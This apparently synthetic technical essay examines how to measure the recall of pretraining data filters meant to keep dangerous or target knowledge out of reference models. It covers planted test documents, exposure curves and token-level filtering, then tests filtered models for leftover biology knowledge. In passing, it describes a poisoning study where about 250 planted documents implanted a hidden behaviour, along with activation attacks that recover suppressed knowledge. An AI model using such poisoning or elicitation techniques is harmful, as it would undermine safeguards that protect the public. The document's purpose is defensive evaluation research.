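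People also miss target documents, especially when almost every document they read is harmless. Two people can read the same documents independently, with some known target documents mixed in to check whether they are paying attention.

### Recall by type of text

An accurate overall figure can still hide a large gap in the filter's coverage. In an invented example, a corpus contains 100,000 documents about eye disease, and the filter catches a far larger share of the specialist writing than of the everyday writing.

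| Type of text | Target documents | Removed | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist (papers, textbooks, clinical guidelines) | 97,000 | 96,806 | 194 | 99.8% |
| Everyday (columns, memoirs, forum posts) | 3,000 | 1,200 | 1,800 | 40% |
| Total | 100,000 | 98,006 | 1,994 | 98% |

Everyday writing makes up 3% of the target text and 90% of the missed text. The reference model would train on almost none of the specialist literature but on most of the everyday writing about eye disease. Someone who tested it with questions about surgical technique might conclude that it was ignorant, even though it could still answer correctly that long-term steroid use can cause cataracts.

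The average recall also depends on the mix of document types. If everyday writing made up 30% of the target text, the same filter would have an overall recall of 82%. In the second Deep Ignorance test set, about 23% of the target documents are papers, 68% are machine rewrites and 10% are web pages. A web corpus would have a different mix, so the 98.21% recall could be wrong for the corpus even if the recall for each type were correct.

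Builders should therefore report recall separately for each language, each kind of writing, and each part of the subject listed in the specification, such as the lens and the retina. They should also report it separately for documents about the subject and documents that only mention it. A random sample of kept documents will rarely contain enough target text to estimate recall for so many categories.

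### Planting test documents

To get around the shortage, a builder can collect several hundred target documents of each type, add them to the corpus, run the filter and count how many of them it removes. Before training, the builder takes out the planted documents that the filter missed, unless they will also be used to test the trained model.

If the filter removes 200 of 500 planted columns and memoirs, its recall on that type of document is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 44%. Estimating recall as precisely from a random sample of kept documents could require reading millions of them.

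Planted documents show how often the filter misses a type of text, but not how much of that type the corpus contains. The builder can estimate the amount from the documents the filter removed. If the filter removed *c* target documents of one type and its recall on that type is *r*, it missed about *c*(1 − *r*)/*r*. The builder can estimate *c* by sorting a sample of the removed target documents by type. If the filter removed 1,200 everyday documents and its recall on them is 40%, it missed about 1,800, or between about 1,500 and 2,200 given the uncertainty in the recall.

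The calculation is less reliable when recall is close to 100% or to zero. One miss among 500 planted specialist papers gives an estimated recall of 99.8%, but the true miss rate could be nearly 1%, which would mean over 900 missed papers in this corpus. An English blocklist might remove no Chinese documents. The formula then can't estimate how many relevant ones it missed, and the only way to find out is to search the Chinese text that was kept.

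The planted documents also have to resemble what is on the web. The rewrites in the Deep Ignorance test set are in effect planted documents, and they tested the filter on lectures and exams as well as papers. But each one started from a target paper, so they were probably easier to catch than documents people wrote for the public. The test answers that Chen and colleagues generated had a similar weakness. For ophthalmology, a builder would do better to have someone who hasn't seen the blocklist collect real patient leaflets, newspaper columns and forum threads. This would still measure recall only for the types of text that somebody thought to collect.

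### Comparing two filters

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably included about half the fish in the lake. A builder can apply the same method with two filters in place of two catches.

If filter A catches *a* target documents, filter B catches *b*, and *m* of these are caught by both, the estimated total number of target documents is *ab*/*m*. The estimated recall of A is *m*/*b*, the share of the target documents caught by B that A also caught. People have to confirm which flagged documents are target text, but they don't have to read the documents that neither filter flagged.

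The estimate assumes that a document missed by one filter is no more likely than any other to be missed by the second. This is usually false for text filters, because the same documents are hard for both. In this invented example, the filters make independent errors within each type of text, but both do much better on specialist writing.

| Type of text | True total | A catches | B catches | Both catch | Estimated total |
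|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 9,000 | 8,550 | 8,100 | 7,695 | 9,000 |
| Everyday | 3,000 | 600 | 300 | 60 | 3,000 |
| All text together | 12,000 | 9,150 | 8,400 | 7,755 | about 9,900 |

When applied to all the text together, the method underestimates the total by about 2,100 documents and so estimates A's recall at 92% instead of the true 76%. Both filters find the easy documents, so they often agree, and this agreement lowers the estimate of how many documents remain.

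Estimating each type separately gives the right totals in this example because the errors are independent within each type. Real types are never that uniform, since some everyday documents contain more medical words than others, so part of the bias would remain. The opposite bias is also possible. If one filter covered English and the other German, they would catch few of the same documents, and the estimated total would be far too high.

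The two stages of the Deep Ignorance filter can't serve as the two catches, because the classifier runs only on documents the blocklist has flagged. A builder could instead run the classifier on a random sample of the whole corpus, but it was trained largely on the same papers that supplied the blocklist's terms, so the two probably miss much of the same text. Chen and colleagues may have seen a similar overlap when they added a list of names to their classifier and found no consistent improvement. They suggest that the classifier may already have caught much of the text containing those names. This explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't cover harmful text that contains none of the names.

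A second filter is more useful if it relies on different evidence from the first. To complement a blocklist, a builder could flag every page that is on, or links to, the website of an eye clinic or patient group, whatever words the page contains. This would catch some plain-language and foreign-language pages that a word list misses. A memoir on a publisher's website would still escape both filters. If neither filter can catch a type of document, the estimate will not reflect how many of those documents the corpus contains.

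## How much missed text it takes to teach a model

A recall figure is easier to judge when expressed as an amount of text. If 0.5% of a 500-billion-token corpus is target text, the corpus contains 2.5 billion tokens of it.

| Filter recall | Target tokens left | Share of the filtered corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 250 million | 0.05% |
| 98% | 50 million | 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 2.5 million | 0.0005% |

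Fifty million tokens would fill about 400 books, enough to teach a person a great deal about eye disease, but they are only one in every 10,000 tokens that the model trains on. Whether 98% recall is good enough depends on whether the amount of target text or its share of the corpus determines how much a model learns.

Text that a filter misses is scattered throughout training, so measuring how much of it is needed to teach a model requires mixing target text into the corpus from the start. Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model needed 100,000 tokens to catch up on medical papers, but that figure can't answer the question because the model read the papers in one block after pretraining, at a learning rate chosen to make it catch up as fast as possible.

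### The bilingual experiment

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, did this with Spanish as the target. They took TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written children's stories with 466 million tokens in English, and used a language model to translate all of it into Spanish, which added 718 million tokens. (Spanish takes more tokens because the tokenizer was built mainly for English.) They knew the language of every story, so they could set the filter's recall to any level. At each level they kept the share of the Spanish that the filter would miss, trained a model with 64 million parameters for one pass over the remaining text, and measured its loss on Spanish stories it had not seen.

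Loss on Spanish text fell quickly once even a little Spanish remained in the training data. A filter with 99% recall left about 7 million Spanish tokens, and the resulting model already predicted Spanish better than one trained on perfectly filtered data.

Part of such a drop can be trivial, because a model that has never trained on Spanish gives common Spanish words almost no probability, and a few stories are enough to correct that. Shilov and colleagues allowed for this by fitting one adjustment per token to every finished model before measuring the loss, so that underrating Spanish words in general no longer raised a model's loss. The quick drop remained after the adjustment.

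A language is still unusually easy to learn from a little leaked text. The same grammar and few hundred words appear in every children's story, so a small sample teaches much of what the rest would. The model had also trained on the English originals of these stories. Medicine is less repetitive, and a model learns little about eyelids from a page about glaucoma. The curve for a set of facts is therefore probably less steep at the start.

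In a second experiment from the same study, Shilov and colleagues tested a more natural leak by training a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, with biology as the target. One filter removed only the articles that Wikipedia's topic classifier labelled biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. A stricter filter also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment, all of which contain some biology. To make the losses comparable, the researchers calculated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach each one.

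| Filter | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment |
|---|---|---|
| Biology articles only | 5% of the unfiltered model's compute | 93% |
| Biology and related articles | 4% | 33% |

The biology scattered through the related articles seems to have taught the model very little, since removing it lowered the figure only from 5% to 4%. The removal also eliminated most of the model's knowledge of the related subjects. The small drop is mildly reassuring about short mentions, but the measure is an average over all the words in biology articles, so knowing a few hundred well-known facts would barely change it.

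### Reading a leak off a curve

The bilingual models also give a way to measure an unknown leak. The builder trains a series of models on the same harmless text, adding no target text to the first and increasing amounts to the others. The builder then plots each model's loss on held-out target text against the amount of target text in its training data, which gives an exposure curve. Finally, the builder measures the loss of the model with the unknown leak on the same held-out text and uses the curve to find how much target text would produce that loss.

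Suppose, with invented values, that the model trained on 500,000 Spanish tokens has a loss of 5.0, the one trained on 1.5 million has a loss of 4.6, and the unknown model has a loss of 4.8. The last loss is halfway between the other two, so a straight line puts the leak at one million tokens. Shilov and colleagues interpolate this way. Real curves fall steeply and then flatten, so the straight line lies above the curve and slightly overstates the leak. Training more models in the steep part of the curve would reduce the error.

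They used the curve to test gradient masking, a training method that confines target knowledge to removable parts of a model. One such model trained on 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish, but its loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000. By this measure, it learned as much Spanish from the unlabelled text as an ordinary model would learn from less than 1% of it.

For a filtered reference model, the reading is the amount of the curve's text that would produce the same loss, not a count of missed tokens. If a medical filter misses 50 million tokens of memoirs and forum posts, the model may end up with the same loss as one trained on 5 million tokens of ordinary medical text. The equivalent amount is more useful than the count because it describes what the model learned, but it depends on the text used to build the curve. A curve built from random target documents will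 mostly reflect textbooks and papers, which the filter catches well. A builder should make a second curve from the kinds of text the filter tends to miss, using the planted documents that got past it.

The series also has to include a model trained on no target text, because a model can do quite well in a domain without any, and a builder who lacked that baseline would mistake this ability for leakage. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained small models on children's stories sorted by topic, leaving out every story on certain topics. The labels were complete, so the filter missed nothing. On the omitted topics, these models still did as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 78% of its training, since a story about a deadline uses much the same English as any other story.

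In another experiment in the study, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and papers, plus about 40 million tokens from each of four specialised domains, such as nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. In one version they labelled only half of the data, and the filter could remove only labelled text. Its recall was therefore about 50%, and about 20 million tokens of each unwanted domain stayed in. The filtered models did as well on those domains as the unfiltered model had after 85% of its training. Half the target text therefore gave much more than half the benefit, although some of that benefit would have come from the other 16 billion tokens.

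Exposure curves take a lot of compute because every point is a complete training run. They are practical for models of a few hundred million parameters. For a model as large as those in Deep Ignorance, a builder would probably have to make the curve with smaller models and hope that its shape holds at the larger size.

### How many documents it takes to teach a fact

Loss on target text depends on style and vocabulary as well as facts. If the target is a set of facts, a more direct measure is how many documents must state a fact before a model can answer a question about it.

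In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. The 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM answered about 25% of questions correctly when around ten documents mentioned both, and more than 55% when around 10,000 did. Well-known facts might be easier to guess, so the researchers also retrained a smaller model without some of the relevant documents, and its accuracy on the affected questions fell.

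In these figures, three tenfold increases in the number of documents raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points, or 10 points each. A filter with 98% recall cuts the number of documents fiftyfold, which is 1.7 tenfold steps. For a fact stated in 10,000 documents, that would lower accuracy from about 55% to about 38%. This rough estimate assumes that the missed documents are as informative as the rest and that each tenfold increase raises accuracy by the same amount. BLOOM is an old model, and newer ones probably need fewer documents. Still, the estimate suggests that 98% recall leaves a large model with a good deal of common knowledge.

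Models can, however, fail to learn rare facts. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into web text in varying proportions. Below a certain share, models memorised almost none of the biographies, even with long training. Above it, the number they memorised rose rapidly. The researchers' explanation is that a model has limited capacity and uses it for whatever reduces its total loss the most. When biographies are a tiny part of the text, learning other material reduces the loss more.

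So a target that makes up 0.01% of a corpus could fall below the threshold and leave almost no trace. But the invented biographies were all about equally common, while some facts about eye disease are much more common than others. Thousands of documents may state that old people get cataracts, while only a few name the gene behind a rare disease of the cornea. The cataract fact can be well above the threshold even when eye disease as a whole makes up a negligible share of the corpus.

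The number of different wordings matters too. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*, trained models on invented biographies and then asked questions about the people in them. Models trained on a single fixed text for each person could memorise the text but could not use it to answer the questions. Models could answer them when the training data included several rewordings of each biography, because the facts were all that the rewordings had in common.

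This makes a raw token count a poor measure of a leak. A patient leaflet copied onto 500 websites may teach a model less than columns by 50 writers about their own cataract operations, and a blocklist tends to miss such columns. Machine-rewritten text also leaks more than its volume would indicate, because it repeats the same facts in different words. To estimate a leak, a builder should remove near-copies from a sample and then count the separate documents that state each fact.

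### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter also misses text inside documents that it was right to keep under its own rules. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, by Rathi and Radford, found that about 77% of the documents in an educational web corpus contained at least one token that a classifier labelled as medical. A classifier that judged whole documents flagged only 18%. A document filter would therefore keep at least 59% of the corpus despite at least one apparently medical token in each document. In at least 19% of the corpus, more than a tenth of each document was medical and the filter would still keep it. Some of these labels are false alarms, but the amount of missed text is still substantial.

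Rathi and Radford removed the medical tokens and kept the rest of each document. They first identified these tokens with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features that people can describe. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, and extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker activity, so that it covered phrases like "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". Then they used these labels to train a classifier that takes less compute to run. The classifier uses the text on both sides of each token, since a word like "virus" can have a medical or a computing meaning.

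The labels can be used in two ways, loss masking and removal. In loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but is not trained to predict them. In removal, a neutral marker replaces them. Masking keeps sentences readable, but the model can still learn from medical words as context for the harmless words that follow. The relearning results suggest that it does. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with removal needed about four times as much medical text as the one trained with masking to catch up with an unfiltered model.

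Rathi and Radford measure each filter's effect as a compute slowdown, which is the computation used to train the filtered model divided by the computation an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on medical text. For their largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and more than 7,000-fold for token removal.

The difference is the best available evidence that short mentions teach a model something, which the experiments on paraphrase and translation could not show. It isn't conclusive, because training never rewards a token-filtered model for producing medical words, so its loss on medical text is bound to be high whatever it has learned about medicine. Question-answering tests are fairer. Models trained on data from either filter scored close to chance on two medical exams, but the token-filtered models did worse than the document-filtered one on one of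 these exams and on the medical part of MMLU. They also gave much worse free-form answers to common health questions.

One published example compares models' answers to the question of whether diabetic retinopathy can be corrected. The unfiltered model described laser surgery and injections. The document-filtered model called it a rare condition in which the pancreas produces too little insulin. That is wrong, but the model had evidently learned the link between diabetes, the pancreas and insulin from documents its filter kept. The model trained with token removal described therapy as a way to manage symptoms and develop a healthier lifestyle. This answer may have come from psychology text, which the filter didn't count as medicine. A single answer is weak evidence, but it illustrates the kind of leftover knowledge a model can have while scoring near chance on multiple-choice questions.

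Token filtering also did less damage to neighbouring subjects than document filtering. Rathi and Radford trained models of 521 million parameters with between 3% and 50% of tokens removed. At equal loss on medical text, the token-filtered models had lower loss on biology than the document-filtered ones. This is expected, since only about half of the tokens in the documents flagged by the document filter were medical.

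Token classifiers also make mistakes. Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the labels and trained new models at each error rate. Small increases in the error rate made filtering much less effective when the rate was low, but made little further difference when it was already high. That fits the bilingual experiment, where the first missed stories also had the largest effect. But flipping labels makes the filter remove text it should keep as well as miss text it should remove, so the test doesn't isolate recall. The errors were also random, whereas a real classifier tends to miss the same kind of phrase every time, which could teach a model a few facts well and others not at all.

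Later clean text doesn't undo an early leak. When Rathi and Radford started filtering only after 40% of training, the filter was about ten times less effective than when it ran throughout, so filtering only the last stages is a poor way to save money.

### Do larger models need better filters?

The evidence so far comes mostly from small models, and researchers disagree about what happens in larger ones. Shilov and colleagues expect larger models to need more accurate filters. They base this on *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). In that study, about 250 malicious documents planted in the training data were enough to implant a hidden behaviour in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

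This invented example uses counts for individual facts. In it, the filter has 98% recall for every fact, and the larger corpus has ten times as many documents of each kind.

| Fact | Documents that state it | Missed | Missed in the larger corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term steroid use can cause cataracts | 50,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| The brand name of an eye drop | 2,000 | 40 | 400 |
| The gene behind a rare corneal disease | 100 | 2 | 20 |

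If a model of any size needs about 100 documents to learn a fact, it learns one of the three facts from the smaller corpus and two from the larger. The filter would need a recall of 99.8% on the larger corpus to keep the number of missed documents the same. Gu and colleagues found that larger models began to memorise biographies when these made up a smaller share of the text, which also suggests that filters need higher recall at larger scales.

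But results on poisoning may not apply to missed text. Souly and colleagues taught models a single behaviour, tied to a rare trigger, with documents written for that purpose. Missed medical text is varied, often vague, and spread over thousands of facts. Their experiment didn't test facts, though it makes it plausible that the number of documents needed to teach one stays roughly constant.

Two studies that trained filtered models at several sizes seem to contradict Shilov and colleagues. Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that the compute slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filter. They used the same classifier at every size and trained larger models on proportionally more text. The filter looked more effective on larger models even though the largest trained on about 30 times as many missed tokens as the smallest.

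Roland and colleagues found the same trend from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can get from any text, while larger models also learn domain-specific content and so lose more when a filter removes it. But every document in this experiment came from a dataset with a known subject, and the filter removed all of the unwanted ones. The results therefore show that a complete filter matters more at larger scale, but not whether a larger model learns more from what an incomplete filter leaves behind. They also did only one training run at each of the two largest sizes.

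The studies conflict less than they seem to, because a slowdown compares the filtered model with an unfiltered one that is also improving. Suppose an unfiltered model trained with computation *C* has a loss on medical text proportional to *C* to the power −*a*, and the filtered model's loss is proportional to *C* to the power −*a*/2. If the two start out equal, the filtered model always matches an unfiltered model trained with the square root of its computation.

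| Computation spent on the filtered model | Unfiltered model with the same medical loss | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 |

The middle column shows the filtered model getting steadily better at medical text as it grows, even though the widening gap in the last column makes filtering look more effective at larger scale. Rathi and Radford found a smaller exponent for filtered models on medical text, but those models' losses still fell with size. The filtered protein models also kept improving on viral proteins as they grew. The gap and the leftover knowledge can therefore grow together, although some of the improvement comes from a better grasp of language in general rather than from leakage.

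The same conversion makes the large slowdowns less impressive. Each model was trained on an amount of text proportional to its size, so training computation rises with the square of the parameter count. A 30-fold slowdown at 1.8 billion parameters therefore means that the document-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. The model trained with token removal did as well as an unfiltered model with about 22 million parameters.

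Glarou and Jaggi report losses directly, which provides a further check. The table shows how much each filter raised the loss on correct answers to medical questions, and how much medical text each model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers.

| Parameters | Loss added by document filter | Loss added by token filter | Tokens to catch up, document filter | Tokens to catch up, token filter |
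|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.39 | 2.39 | 130,000 | 160,000 |
| 224 million | 1.24 | 2.47 | 120,000 | 180,000 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 2.61 | 120,000 | 180,000 |
| 1.03 billion | 1.27 | 3.04 | 100,000 | 230,000 |

The document filter's effect did not grow by either measure. The token filter's effect did grow, although part of the last increase comes from a stricter setting that removed 20% of tokens instead of 15%.

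This doesn't have to contradict the growing slowdown that Rathi and Radford found for document filtering. They calculated the slowdown from loss on medical papers, not on exam answers. The slowdown can also grow while the gap in loss between the filtered and unfiltered models stays the same, because further reductions take more computation as loss falls. For example, if an unfiltered model needs ten times the computation to go from a loss of 3.3 to 3.0, the same power law requires almost 30 times the computation to go from 2.3 to 2.0. A constant gap of 0.3 would then make the filter look three times as effective at the lower loss.

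Shilov and colleagues are probably right about the direction of scale's effect if the goal is an ignorant model, though the evidence that filtering improves with scale is sound if a weaker model is enough. A reference model has to be ignorant, so the relevant measure is how much it knows, rather than how much less it knows than an unfiltered model. Rathi and Radford themselves suggest that very capable models could learn a dangerous skill from a few samples that slip through, and that the benefit of filtering would then shrink again at some size. None of the experiments with filtered language models described here tested this directly.

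To test this directly, researchers could train models of four or five sizes, leaving 0%, 1%, 2% and 5% of the target text in the corpus at each size, and ask every model the same factual questions. If the number of correct answers rises faster with size at 2% than at 0%, larger models do need better filters. Until someone runs this test, a builder who tries out a filter on a small model should not assume that the same recall will be enough for the full-sized one.

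## Testing the trained model for leftover knowledge

After training a reference model, a builder can test it directly for the target knowledge instead of inferring leakage from an estimate of filter recall. The results can still be hard to interpret because they can differ greatly between tests. In the Deep Ignorance models, the blocklist-only filter removed less than half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing on one test and all of it on another.

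### The Deep Ignorance scores

O'Brien and colleagues used the two harder versions of WMDP-Bio. One has 868 multiple-choice questions, and the other is a cloze test with 1,076 questions. In the cloze test, the researchers measure separately how probable the model finds each answer after the question, adjust for the answer's length, and count the question as correct if the right answer is the most probable. Guessing would score about 25% on either test.

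| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Multiple choice | Advantage removed | Cloze | Advantage removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | | 36.34% | |
| Blocklist-only | Blocklist-only | 35.37% | 42% | 24.44% | All |
| Blocklist-only | Two-stage | 33.99% | 50% | 26.77% | 84% |
| Two-stage | Two-stage | 35.25% | 43% | 25.74% | 93% |
| Two-stage | Blocklist-only | 36.75% | 35% | 25.19% | 98% |

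On multiple choice, the unfiltered model scored 17.97 points above chance. The model trained with the blocklist-only filter throughout scored 7.60 points lower, so the filter removed 42% of that advantage and left about ten points. On the cloze test, the same filtered model scored slightly below chance.

*Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) states the common assumption that a score near 25% on a four-option test indicates successful removal. By that standard, the blocklist-only model passes one test and fails the other.

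### Sampling error

The questions in a test are a sample of those that could have been asked, so every score has a standard error. The standard error of a score *p* on *n* questions is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. For a score near 35% on 868 questions, this is about 1.6 points, and the standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 2.3 points.

The four filtered models scored between 33.99% and 36.75% on multiple choice, a range of 2.76 points or 24 questions. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. All four models answered the same questions, so comparing them question by question would be more precise, but even that might not establish their order. Suppose the best and worst models differ on 200 questions, with the best right on 112 and the worst right on 88. A fair coin tossed 200 times would give a split at least that uneven about one time in ten.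 The order also depends on the test. The mixed model, which uses the blocklist-only filter in pretraining and the two-stage filter in annealing, has the lowest multiple-choice score of the four but the highest cloze score.

The study reports slightly different scores for the same model in different tables. The unfiltered model's percentages work out to 373, 375 or 378 correct answers, and the blocklist-only model's to 307 or 301. Differences in training can add much more variation. On LAMBADA, which tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage, the filtered models scored from 47% to 54%, although the test has nothing to do with biology.

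Every filtered model still scored clearly below the unfiltered one on both tests, and well above 25% on multiple choice. The cloze result is less conclusive than "all" suggests, because the 95% confidence interval for 24.44% extends to about 27%. Up to two points of real knowledge could therefore remain, or nearly a fifth of the unfiltered model's advantage.

### Test-taking skill

The remaining ten points on multiple choice could come from leakage, correct inferences based on permitted biology, or skill at multiple-choice tests. Comparing the two formats suggests that test-taking skill explains much of this remainder.

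If the ten points came from having some of the unfiltered model's knowledge, the blocklist-only model should also score higher on the cloze test. The unfiltered model's advantage on the cloze test was 63% as large as on multiple choice. At that ratio, the blocklist-only model would have a cloze score of about 31.5%, but its actual score was about five standard errors lower. However, vague knowledge might help a model rule out wrong options without making the right answer the most probable one. The relationship between the formats also varies between models. Gemma-3 4B, an open model from Google, beat the unfiltered Deep Ignorance model by nine points on multiple choice but did about equally well on the cloze test.

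The original WMDP-Bio contains many clues that can help a model guess the right answer without knowing the biology. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) found that the longest answer is right in 42% of the questions, slightly below O'Brien and colleagues' 46%, perhaps because the two measured length differently. It also found that options such as "All of the above" are right most of the time, and that a small model, gemma-2b-it, tended to choose "All of the above" even when it came first in the list. Gemma-2b-it answered 172 questions correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options. For 39 of these questions, it still chose the right answer in every order when the question was hidden.

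The 868-question version leaves out the 405 questions that three larger models all got right from the options alone, but some shortcuts must have survived. With the questions hidden, the three models scored 54.67%, 51.38% and 50.12% on the full test, so they would still score about 33.5%, 28.7% and 26.8% on the remaining 868. The highest scorer, Llama 3.3 70B, would be within two points of the blocklist-only model's score without seeing the questions.

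Llama is about ten times larger than the filtered models and may be better at guessing. But the removal was based on these three models' successes, so a fourth model of similar ability would probably find more shortcuts in what was left. A stricter screen would not require all three models to succeed. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, uses a majority vote of three models. It found that a single model gives broadly similar but noisier results.

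The filtered models can use shortcuts. On the 405 removed shortcut questions, the blocklist-only model scored 49.14% and the mixed model 56.79%. The unfiltered model scored 73.33%, so knowing some biology evidently helps with shortcuts too, perhaps because it makes a realistic option easier to recognise. The mixed model was trained on more biology-like text during annealing, when documents cleared by the classifier replaced the filtered-out ones. It did better than the blocklist-only model on the shortcut questions but no better on the other 868. This is only one comparison, but it fits the earlier experiment in which training on deliberately false documents often raised test scores.

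An attack on the models' internal activity gave a similar result. O'Brien and colleagues searched for a small change to this activity that would make a model answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied the same change while the model took the test. The attack was surprisingly effective on multiple choice but not on the cloze test. They suspect that it brought out general heuristics for multiple-choice questions.

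There is some evidence of this from cybersecurity too. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) looked at 21 questions on which an attack had raised an unlearned model's accuracy. The correct answer was the longest option in 52% of them, compared with 14% of seven other questions, though both samples are very small. The scoring method can also change the result. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) found that fine-tuning could restore a model's original score when the researchers scored the letter it chose, but restored less of it when they scored the probability of the answer's text.

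Filtering might also have lowered scores by removing examples of multiple-choice questions, which would make the filtered models look more ignorant than they are. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training the unfiltered and mixed models on 98,764 multiple-choice documents screened with the blocklist. Both models gained about two points, and the gap between them stayed just under ten points. Lack of practice with multiple-choice questions therefore doesn't explain the filtered model's lower score.

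### Inference from permitted text

Some of the questions may be answerable from ordinary biology. *SHRED* (2026) took long words from the correct answers and searched for them in the papers released with WMDP, the same collection that supplied the terms for the Deep Ignorance blocklist. For biology, 92.9% of the answers shared at least one such word with the papers, but many matches were coincidental. The paper concludes that a substantial share of WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions, taken together, depends on knowledge from outside the collection. A filter based on those papers may leave some of that knowledge in the corpus. Whether this counts as leakage depends on where the builder set the boundary of the target knowledge.

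A model can also learn much of a skill from data that contain no examples of it. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained chess models on games in which neither king was ever in check. They replayed the training games and found no position with a king in check, so there was no leak. They then tested the models on positions in which the king was in check. Among the legal moves, the models gave the top rank to the move actually played in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on ordinary games. Apparently the models had learned which replies to check were good from the rest of chess.

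They lacked the rule that a player must respond to the check. In a related experiment, a model read games containing checks but was never trained to predict the replies. It gave about half of its probability to moves that would have been legal only if the king were not in check, compared with 2% for a fully trained model. Yet when Marosi and Antal considered only the legal moves, the model's highest-probability move matched the move played in 64% of positions, against 68% for the fully trained model and 30% by chance. A multiple-choice test that listed only legal moves would therefore have found the two models almost equal, despite the large difference between them when any move is allowed.

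So the ten points are weak evidence of leakage in the Deep Ignorance models. Showing each filtered model only the answer choices for the 868 questions would help narrow down the explanation. If the blocklist-only model still scored about 35%, test-taking skill would be enough to explain its result.

### A sequence of tests

No single test can separate leftover knowledge from everything else that affects a score, but a builder can combine several tests, starting with those that take the least work.

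| Test | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze questions | Whether the model finds the right answer most probable without comparing options | Misses knowledge the model would express in other words |
| Few-shot prompts | Whether a low score came from misunderstanding the task | Examples can also teach test-taking |
| Loss on held-out text | Small amounts of learning | Mixes facts with style and vocabulary |
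| Fresh questions on arbitrary details | Facts the model is unlikely to have inferred | Covers only the details someone chose to ask about |
| Matched questions from a permitted field | How much of a low score comes from general weakness | The two fields may not be equally hard |
| Relearning cost | Traces of learning that don't affect the answers | Also depends on the model's general ability |

#### Cloze questions and free answers

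A cloze question could test whether the ophthalmology model knows what long-term use of steroid tablets does to the lens of the eye, by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to four answers. Questions that refer to their own answer options must be removed, and O'Brien and colleagues excluded 197 of them from WMDP-Bio.

The unfiltered model should take every test too, because if it fails a test, the filtered model's failure on that test isn't evidence that filtering worked. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford) reports that the smaller unfiltered models were too weak on multiple-choice and free-answer tests to show whether filtering had worked, so it uses these tests only on the largest models.

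A model can also score near chance and still have leftover knowledge, as the document-filtered model's answer about diabetic retinopathy suggested. A builder should therefore have people or a language model grade some free-form answers as well. Rathi and Radford had a language model grade answers to common health questions for relevance, coherence and correctness.

#### Few-shot prompts

A few-shot prompt shows the model worked examples before the question. O'Brien and colleagues used 16 question-and-answer pairs. Such prompts can bring out abilities that a plain question doesn't. Rathi and Radford mention GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents with occasional scraps of French. Its developers could get basic French out of it by putting suitable text in the prompt.

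The model may also learn from the examples how the test works, such as how long the right answers tend to be. To check for this, the builder can run the test once with examples about eye disease and once with examples about geology in the same format. If both raise the score equally, the improvement probably comes from the format. If the eye examples help more, the builder should check that none of them contains facts that answer the test questions.

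#### Loss on held-out text

Accuracy changes only when a different answer becomes the most probable. Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% before some leaked text enters the corpus and 5% after, while a wrong answer stays at 10%. Accuracy on that question is zero both times, but the loss on the correct answer falls by 0.92, the natural logarithm of 2.5. Glarou and Jaggi measured the loss on correct answers because the accuracy of small models can stay near chance.

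The builder should also measure the loss on wrong answers. A model that has only become more familiar with medical words will assign higher probability to both right and wrong answers. Leftover knowledge should raise the probability of right answers more than that of wrong ones.

When testing a model on ordinary text, it helps to score only its predictions of words that require knowledge of the subject. Marosi and Antal did this with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a corpus from which they had removed all but 3% of the text about Rust, a programming language. On those words, the model's top prediction was right 52% of the time, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model of similar general ability. When the models wrote short Rust functions, 18% of the filtered model's attempts compiled, compared with 45% of the unfiltered model's. The filtered model kept about two thirds of the unfiltered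 model's accuracy at predicting the words but only 40% of its success at writing code that compiles. Some of this ability may have come from other programming languages rather than the remaining Rust text.

#### Fresh questions on arbitrary details

Questions about arbitrary details, such as which company makes a particular eye drop, should be newly written, because published questions may have leaked into the corpus along with their answers. The details should cover all parts of the subject and come from everyday writing as well as papers.

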